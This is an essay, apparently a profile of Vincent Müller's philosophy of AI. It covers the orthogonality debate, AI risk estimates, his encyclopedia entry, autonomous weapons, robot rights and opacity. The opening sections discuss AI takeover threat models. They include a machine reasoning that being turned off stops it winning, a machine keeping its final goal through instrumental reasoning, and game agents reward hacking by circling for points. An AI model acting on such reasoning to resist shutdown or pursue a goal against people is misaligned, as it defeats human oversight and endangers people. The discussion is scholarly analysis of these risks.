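Their own example is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They argue that, on the standard picture, it can have the thoughts on the left but not those on the right.

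| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can rob a bank and bribe my opponent to let me win. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I cannot win if somebody turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

They find the line between the columns arbitrary. They also concede that notions of intelligence may form a continuum and that engineers might find a "middle way", but do not pursue this. This concession is important because a machine that plans across many frames and is indifferent to ethics is exactly what their opponents fear.

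### Two repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, reflection cannot reveal a better one, and the orthogonality thesis holds even for general intelligence. But they argue that somebody who warns of extinction would then mean only that it is bad by his own values, and he could not even discuss the matter with a person who welcomes it. This exaggerates the problem, because people who want humanity to survive can agree on what threatens it without first settling whether their values are objective.

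The other repair is to assume that the machine has moral insight without moral motivation, so it sees that its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway. Kant thought that real moral insight brings motivation, while Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Müller and Cannon ask whether insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would then be dangerous. They add that anyone who assumes moral insight without moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

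Here they seem to misjudge the opposing view. The paperclip machine is strongly motivated, but only to make paperclips. And the claim that a machine could know what is right without wanting to do it hardly replaces the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about goals, not beliefs, so its defenders take it to mean something close to that claim.

Their conclusion is limited, because instrumental AI could still cause severe damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They also admit that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that such a large possible loss is worth investigating.

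### Knowing what is right and wanting it

Cannon posted a summary of the paper online and invited criticism. Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis does not stop a machine from considering ethical claims. Similarly, an atheist can master a religion's dietary laws without following them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had commented on a draft of the paper, developed this objection in detail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He separates two senses of "accessible". A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider every thought in the right-hand column, but whether it would accept them depends on what they mean. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that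 it is. Language models have since illustrated the distinction, because they write competent ethical arguments on request, but nobody can tell from the arguments alone how the models will behave.

Häggström also explains why reflection would usually not change a final goal. Suppose that the paperclip machine evaluates protecting ecosystems as an alternative goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. In the formula, replacing u is another action that the machine rates by its current u. Keeping the old goal nearly always produces more paperclips, so the machine keeps it.

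There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a stronger AI orders the machine to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, it gets 10^17 paperclips, a heap the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because of any moral insight. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses such cases to argue against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases don't refute a weaker version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment.

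Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can hardly think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. This is too quick, since an ability that can serve a goal may also be able to change one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He admits that this is somewhat circular, and it assumes that machines with such stable final goals are possible.

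In the online discussion, Müller agreed that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals depend on one another, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything at all. He also conceded that the singularity claim might be too strong, since the argument may not require that AI would definitely escape control. But he thought that the other side arrived at their picture of instrumental intelligence by imagining what they themselves would do with a strange utility function. He wrote that they also needed to explain what the machines that engineers are actually building would do.

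Leonard Dung offered part of such an account in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* in 2024, when he was working at Müller's research centre in Erlangen. He points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers choose the reward and can train a system to excel at collecting almost any, including silly ones, so ability and goal are independent in these systems. For example, some systems trained on video games learned to collect points with great skill by going round in circles instead of playing as intended.

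Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs, and whether the point extends to systems trained in other ways. Another gap is that a trained system may end up with a goal that differs from the reward used in training. That would not help Müller and Cannon much, though, because a goal that even the designers did not choose is no more likely to be moral.

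People seem to revise their final goals, and Dung has two answers to this. The first is that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers make this doubtful, unless some other drive is stronger. His second, better answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in people.

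### If there are moral truths

Häggström takes one possibility, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", more seriously than the rest. It has three parts: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that knows this morality will act on it. If all three hold, the paperclip machine would drop its goal. He is sceptical but gives the idea a nonzero probability, so it lowers the probability of catastrophe. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

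Even a perfectly moral machine might be bad for humans. If pleasure were the only good, the machine would have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom discussed this case and proposed reserving the Milky Way for humanity. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate it.

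The third requirement is a strong form of moral internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung argues that this offers no protection even if it is true. Internalists accept that some people talk expertly about morality without caring about it, but say that these people are not making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, so the truth of internalism would not stop such a machine from killing everyone.

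Dung also cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

### What is still in dispute

All sides can agree that a superintelligence could think about ethics. They disagree about whether thinking can change a final goal when the change serves nothing the agent already wants. Häggström and Dung hold that only existing goals can motivate an agent. Müller and Cannon believe that general intelligence includes the ability to revise goals on better grounds, as people seem to do. But it is hard to tell whether a person who gives up a career to care for the poor has acquired a new final goal or found out what she wanted all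 along. Trained AI systems may also have muddled goals, more like a person's than the paperclip machine's, in which case the argument from a single fixed utility function would apply less well to them.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right about this, the risk remains. Humans can reflect on their goals, yet some very capable people have organised mass murder. The case for existential risk requires only a real chance that a superintelligence would have some goal that conflicts with human survival, not that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Müller and Cannon have shown that the orthogonality thesis needs a defence when it is about general intelligence, but not that reflection would make a superintelligence safe. Müller did not claim that it would. He wrote online that they were looking for a sound argument for existential risk and had not found one.

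He took the idea further in a January 2022 talk, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition* (Müller, 2022), where he describes general intelligence as including "normative metacognition", the ability to reflect on one's own goals. He also distinguishes real goals from "as-if" goals. A real goal has subjective value for the agent, who aims for it and is aware of it. A robot that returns to its charging station has only an "as-if" goal, a setpoint that somebody else defined. This fits his argument about symbol grounding, in which desire was the crucial thing a computer lacked.

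However, the distinction may support the existential risk argument instead of answering it. A machine that pursues an as-if goal and cannot question it is close to the machine that Bostrom describes. Müller could reply that without real goals such a machine would never become general enough to escape control. But AI agents now carry out long tasks in many fields, and if they have only as-if goals, a machine can evidently become fairly general without real ones.

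### Müller's view of AI progress and risk

Müller's expectations about AI have changed more than his doubts about computers as minds. In his 2006 Greek article, he expected no radical progress until people understood the brain much better, and wrote that a computer alone would not produce thought, though some other machine might. By 2014 he saw machines more intelligent than humans as something to prepare for. In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he argued that even a fairly low probability made it necessary to think about the risk at once. He wanted researchers to estimate future progress, work out how to build controllable systems, and ask whether some lines of research were best avoided.

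Four years later he examined the case for rapid progress. The title of Müller (2018), in *In 30 Schritten zum Mond?* ("To the Moon in 30 Steps?"), refers to a puzzle about exponential growth. If the first step is one metre long and each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps cover 2^30 − 1 metres, or more than a million kilometres, almost three times the distance to the Moon. Müller argued that growth in computing speed and data would go on producing progress in AI only under five assumptions, all of which he considered dubious:

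- intelligence is one-dimensional and measurable;
- AI does not need cognitive science;
- computation is sufficient for cognition;
- present techniques and architectures can scale far enough;
- developers can get the technology all the way from the laboratory to practical use.

Two of these have turned out much better than he expected. Developers built today's language models largely by scaling up neural networks, with little help from cognitive science. His doubt about a single measure of intelligence still looks sound, because the same system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another, but progress depended less on there being such a measure than he thought.

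He has since turned to how much attention the distant future deserves. *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* (Müller 2025; FAU's record also dates the chapter to 2026) rejects the choice between problems already in sight and problems that may come later, arguing that any rational agent considers both. The choice seems forced only to people who believe that humanity is in a unique situation, which Müller calls an "ethical singularity". The one serious argument for this belief assumes that the long-term situation is significantly different ethically, and that we should accept "ethical fanaticism", which lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh any ordinary benefit. For example, a fanatic would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 lives to saving a million people for certain, because the expected number of lives saved is ten times higher. Müller finds little in favour of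 either assumption and recommends returning to the "normal balance" of expected utility.

The recommendation is sensible, but expected utility does not rule out fanaticism. The fanatic in the example just multiplies probabilities by values, so a balanced view also needs some limit on how much very small probabilities or very large values can count. Not everyone who worries about extinction relies on tiny probabilities. Häggström, who estimates the risk at about 10%, expressly rejects such arguments, and a 10% risk would deserve a great deal of attention by any ordinary standard.

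Müller mostly reports the debate in the existential risk section of the 2026 version of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He presents the case for concern in two steps: AI surpasses human intelligence and escapes control, and then a catastrophe becomes significantly likely. Optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei accept only the first step. Müller cites Dung's defence of orthogonality alongside his own paper with Cannon and does not say who is right.

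He also describes his own argument differently. In the 2021 version, the orthogonality thesis clashed with the singularity claim, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it clashes with instrumental convergence, an agent's supposed tendency to seek resources whatever its final goal. This is a better target, because a chess computer leaves the frame of chess when it starts looking for resources. But the new version does not answer Häggström, who holds that seeking resources and keeping one's final goal both follow from the same instrumental reasoning.

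Müller now writes that computing power has grown even faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted, and that this has changed estimates of when machines might match human professionals. He remains wary of fanaticism and thinks that too much caution has drawbacks, as does too much risk. But he also thinks that even philosophers with compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong", and that the discussion can be worthwhile even for those who consider the probability very low.

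## The Stanford Encyclopedia entry and positions in AI ethics

Müller's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* covers AI ethics from privacy to the moral status of machines, and only a small part of it concerns existential risk. The encyclopedia is a free online reference work that had nearly 1,600 entries when Müller's entry first appeared in April 2020, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Vincent Müller publishes Stanford Encyclopedia Article on Ethics of AI*. Specialists write the entries under their own names, other specialists referee them, and the editors expect authors to keep them up to date. Students and researchers often start there on a new subject, so an author can influence which questions they consider central. Müller had more freedom to do this than most because in 2020 he found no authoritative overviews of AI ethics and had to propose his own way of organizing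 the subject.

### The entry in 2020 and 2026

The 2020 version has three main parts. The longest treats AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use. It covers privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and autonomous systems. Müller then turns to AI systems as subjects and asks whether a machine could act ethically, bear responsibility or have rights. The last part is about the singularity.

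He also set out to "deflate the non-issues", such as the "trolley problem" for self-driving cars, in which a car has to choose whom to kill in an unavoidable crash. Philosophers invented trolley cases to test moral theories, and gave the person choosing a few fixed options and perfect knowledge, which no driver has. Müller thinks the cases contribute nothing new to the programming of cars. Traffic law already covers most of the common ethical problems of driving, such as speeding and risky overtaking.

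Müller counts a problem as one for AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Killing with AI is not an ethical problem in this sense, but whether it is ever permissible is one. Getting a system to do what everybody agrees it should do is a technical problem, and much safety work is of this kind. In 2020 he complained that the press discussed risk and security as though people already knew what would be best and only had to achieve it.

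In the 2026 version, he argues against framing AI ethics entirely in terms of risk. His account of the EU's AI Act illustrates one difficulty with that framing, since the act sorts uses of AI by risk but has to include "risks to rights" as well as risks of harm. Someone who secretly reads another person's messages wrongs that person even if she never suffers for it, and an estimate of expected harm would leave out this wrong.

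Müller's test would exclude much of his own entry. In the section on privacy, he writes that data collection by the largest technology companies appears to rest on deception and on exploiting human weaknesses. We can tell that this is wrong without philosophical analysis. As Müller explains, the difficulty is that the companies are powerful and the rules are hard to enforce.

The 2026 version covers politics in more detail. In 2020 Müller dealt with policy issue by issue and ended with superintelligence, but the new version ends with a separate section on AI policy. It also discusses propaganda, the economy and the natural environment much more fully. On energy, he cites an estimate that AI processors used 0.04% of the world's electricity in 2022, about a tenth of what Bitcoin mining used, and another that all AI systems together would use close to as much as the Netherlands by 2025. He adds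 that it is not clear what philosophers could contribute on this subject.

Some of his judgments have changed too. In 2020 he wrote that governments had produced very little AI policy. He now describes the AI Act, but thinks that hopes for worldwide rules are low because the United States and China care more about competitive advantage. He thinks AI is clearly affecting the labour market. So far it seems to have increased employment overall, but he expects this may change. He writes that most predictions of the last five years underestimated AI, after a long history of overestimates. But he adds that jobs keep turning out to be more complicated than forecasters think, and gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

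Müller ends the entry by asking how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is about AI rather than an imagined technology. He wants philosophers to help develop "a positive vision for human society". In the section on the economy, he considers one candidate, the "age of leisure" that John Maynard Keynes predicted for about 2030. Societies have already reached the wealth Keynes expected, yet people still work. Müller leaves open whether such an age would be desirable.

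Some of the people who worry most about superintelligence received the first version warmly. On an online forum where many of them write, one reader called it a fair and competent summary, and another admitted to having had very low expectations. But they objected to Müller's remark that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional and never discuss it at length. One reader recalled that Bostrom expressly says his argument does not need this assumption, while another agreed with Müller that Bostrom's account was vague. A third compared intelligence with physical fitness, saying that sprinters and high jumpers excel at different things, but the abilities go together closely enough for people to call someone fit.

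Müller suggested that intelligent species might all be destroyed by their own AI, which would help to explain why we see no life elsewhere. Another objection was that an AI that destroyed its makers to use their matter would probably go on to spread through space, where astronomers could see it. One commenter also warned that encyclopedia entries are written by people with opinions of their own. Müller has argued for his views on autonomous weapons, robot rights and opacity in separate papers.

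### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each attack. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A court would try a human pilot for this, but it is unclear whom it should try here. The designers built a system that learns from experience, so they could not predict or control what it did. The commander is no more responsible for the machine's disobedience than for a human subordinate's. And nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, so he concludes that nobody may use such weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers holding the robot itself responsible, a solution few have taken seriously.

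In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that commanders and politicians who deploy an almost autonomous machine must answer for what it does. They compare Sparrow's aircraft with child soldiers. A child with a rifle may not be fully responsible for the people he shoots, but the adults who armed him and sent him out are. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses this point in favour of the weapons, arguing that young soldiers will carry less of the blame for mistakes if it spreads to operators and defence contractors.

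Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to a certain degree of reliability, its "tolerance level". If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame, and if the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the river rises to a level expected once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, people may die without anyone being to blame. Robots would have a tolerance level too. If it allowed them to attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, there might be nobody to blame for the resulting deaths either.

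One argument that morality allows no such errors is about fairness. On this argument, a country that sends robots to war makes its own soldiers safe but exposes the enemy's civilians to a new risk that they never accepted and gain nothing from. Simpson and Müller reply that this risk should be compared with the risk from the human soldiers the civilians would otherwise face. If a force that includes robots is less likely to wrongly kill civilians than an all-human one, the civilians gain, just as villagers below a dam gain if the dam is less likely to drown them than the river was.

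A lower risk can still be shared unfairly. Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected, and compare four ways to reduce that number. The first two come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
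| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F is objectionable because it makes the risk to a million people five times as high to benefit the rest. Robots resemble G, which makes everyone safer, though some more than others. H would be fairer, but robots cannot achieve it, because they take one side's soldiers off the battlefield while the other side's civilians remain there. Rejecting G because it is less fair would leave people in greater danger for the sake of equality.

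Simpson and Müller therefore require r2 to be lower than r1 and as low as is technologically feasible. They expect some robots to meet both conditions, such as those used in submarine warfare or those that attack only armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature. The paper's slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," and they argue that governments should test and license the weapons.

The comparison's weak point is that it takes the war as given. If robots halved civilians' risk in a war but made war three times as likely, civilians' overall risk would rise by half. A dam, by contrast, does not make heavy rain more likely. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots might make war too likely, but they list this among their unsettled questions. That possibility belongs in their first condition, because civilians asked to accept the robots would want to know their whole risk.

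Müller addressed the point in his chapter "Autonomous killer robots are probably good news" (2016). According to the abstract on his website, the weapons would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with existing remote-controlled ones, and they would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. He was more cautious in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he wrote that a lower hurdle to using such weapons and a smaller chance of being held accountable would make their use more likely. He added that the main threat was arguably from asymmetric conflicts and non-state groups, including criminals. In the 2026 version he considers a total ban no longer realistic, a political judgment that doesn't imply a ban would be wrong.

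Sparrow has moved some way towards his critics. In *Robots and respect*, he accepts that the usual criticisms do not rule out autonomous weapons in constrained roles against particular targets, though he thinks their use against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He still supports a ban because he thinks people owe one another a kind of respect even in war. Simpson and Müller had replied to an earlier version of this argument that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. But people can also get used to wrongs, so the objection could be right even if people stop raising it.

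### Robot rights

In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) considers what people may do to robots. He counts a being as having moral status if it is a moral agent, which has obligations, or a moral patient, to which others have obligations. An animal that feels pain but cannot justify its choices is a patient but not an agent. Müller defends the orthodox view that moral status depends on a being's properties, especially sentience. Present robots lack these properties, but on this view a future robot that had them would have moral status.

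The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel instead take a "relational" approach. On their view, a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it, so people construct that status rather than simply working it out from what the robot is.

Müller reconstructs this as a short argument: whatever a person feels responsible towards has moral status, some people feel responsible towards robots, so robots have moral status. He then replaces the robots with pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects others to treat them with care, but it would be absurd to conclude that pencils have moral status. A society of pencil-worshippers would not change this. They could ask visitors to respect their customs, but not to believe that pencils are moral patients.

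His more serious objection is that on the relational view nobody can be mistaken about moral status. Some of the worst atrocities in history rested on the claim that certain people had no rights. If their moral status depended on how others decided to respond to them, that claim could not have been false, and giving it up would not have been progress.

Coeckelbergh's earlier paper *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010) could serve as a reply. He holds that an entity's features still matter morally, but as people experience them within a relationship and a social context. A robot that seems to flinch has a feature people can respond to, unlike a pencil, so moral status is not just a matter of whim. This weakens the pencil example more than it weakens the charge of relativism, because slave owners also experienced other people's features within a social context. A defender of the relational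 view needs some way to show that the slave owners got them wrong.

Müller makes the same charge against John Danaher, who argues that a robot should have the same moral status as a being that behaves in roughly the same way. The charge is less fair here, because Danaher's standard is behaviour, which a robot could meet even if everyone wrongly denied that it had any moral status. Müller's better objection is that good evidence can mislead, since engineers may design a robot to look as though it feels pain.

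Müller allows that people can wrong someone by damaging an object. If a visitor deliberately steps on a child's teddy bear, he wrongs the child. The bear deserves consideration because of its owner, and Müller calls this "derived moral status". He compares it to the value of money, which comes from people. A robot can also have derived status, but it would lose that status if nobody cared about it any more. Müller notes that Coeckelbergh has recently taken a similar position. He also thinks that how people treat robots can reveal something about their character, even when it affects nobody else.

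He also raises the problem that rights need a bearer, and many AI systems have no particular body or self. This problem has since become more important. A chatbot may hold thousands of conversations at once, and it is unclear whether the bearer would be the trained model, each running copy or each conversation.

Müller concludes that present-day robots have no moral status and calls the question "settled". This is stronger than his argument allows, because he also says that there is no proper scientific test for conscious experience. He rightly replies that uncertainty alone does not oblige us to treat trees as sentient. But he thinks that researchers should judge such cases by behaviour and inner structure, and AI systems have changed a great deal in both since 2021, so his method requires a new assessment.

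### Three grades of opacity

People also find it hard to understand how AI systems make decisions about them. Suppose a bank's computer refuses a woman a credit card, and she asks why. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) holds that she wants a justification as well as a causal explanation, because she needs to know whether the bank used fair criteria. He distinguishes three ways she might fail to get an answer to this or related questions.

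- Opacity is shallow if the bank could find out the reasons but tells her only that the system has decided. The bank has the power to keep her in the dark, and a law could make it answer.
- Standard opacity affects the experts too. A neural network has found patterns in past data, and neither the bank's analysts nor the programmers can say how it reached its result. A legal right to an explanation is of little use if nobody has one.
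- Deep opacity concerns what her data might ever reveal. Analysts can find out what a given method extracts from her payment records today, but not what a future method might extract, or what the records would show in combination with another dataset.

The difference between the second and the third is less a matter of degree than the word "grades" suggests. If the bank replaced its neural network with a simple published formula, it could tell the woman exactly why it refused her, but she still would not know whether somebody could one day use her payments to infer an illness or her political views.

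Müller thinks that deep opacity undermines informed consent, one of the main protections in EU data law. To give informed consent, a bank customer would have to know at least the main implications of handing over her data. If nobody can know them, even an honest bank cannot tell her. The bank also cannot promise that the data will stay anonymous after it removes her name, because a single rare property, such as an unusual nationality, may be enough to identify her.

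The argument works best against open-ended consent. Patients agree to drug trials without knowing every side effect, and most people think this consent is valid if the doctors are frank about the uncertainty. The woman could likewise agree to one use of her data for a limited period. EU law already restricts how long companies may keep data and what they may use it for, but these limits protect her only if somebody enforces them.

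Müller's preferred remedy is to avoid collecting identifiable data at all. In one method, a coin toss decides whether each person in a survey answers truthfully or at random. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

y = p/2 + 1/4.

If 35% say yes, the researchers can work out that p is about 20%, but they cannot tell whether any particular yes was true. That estimate is enough for an epidemiologist, who studies populations. The bank has to decide about one woman, so it cannot use answers that may be random.
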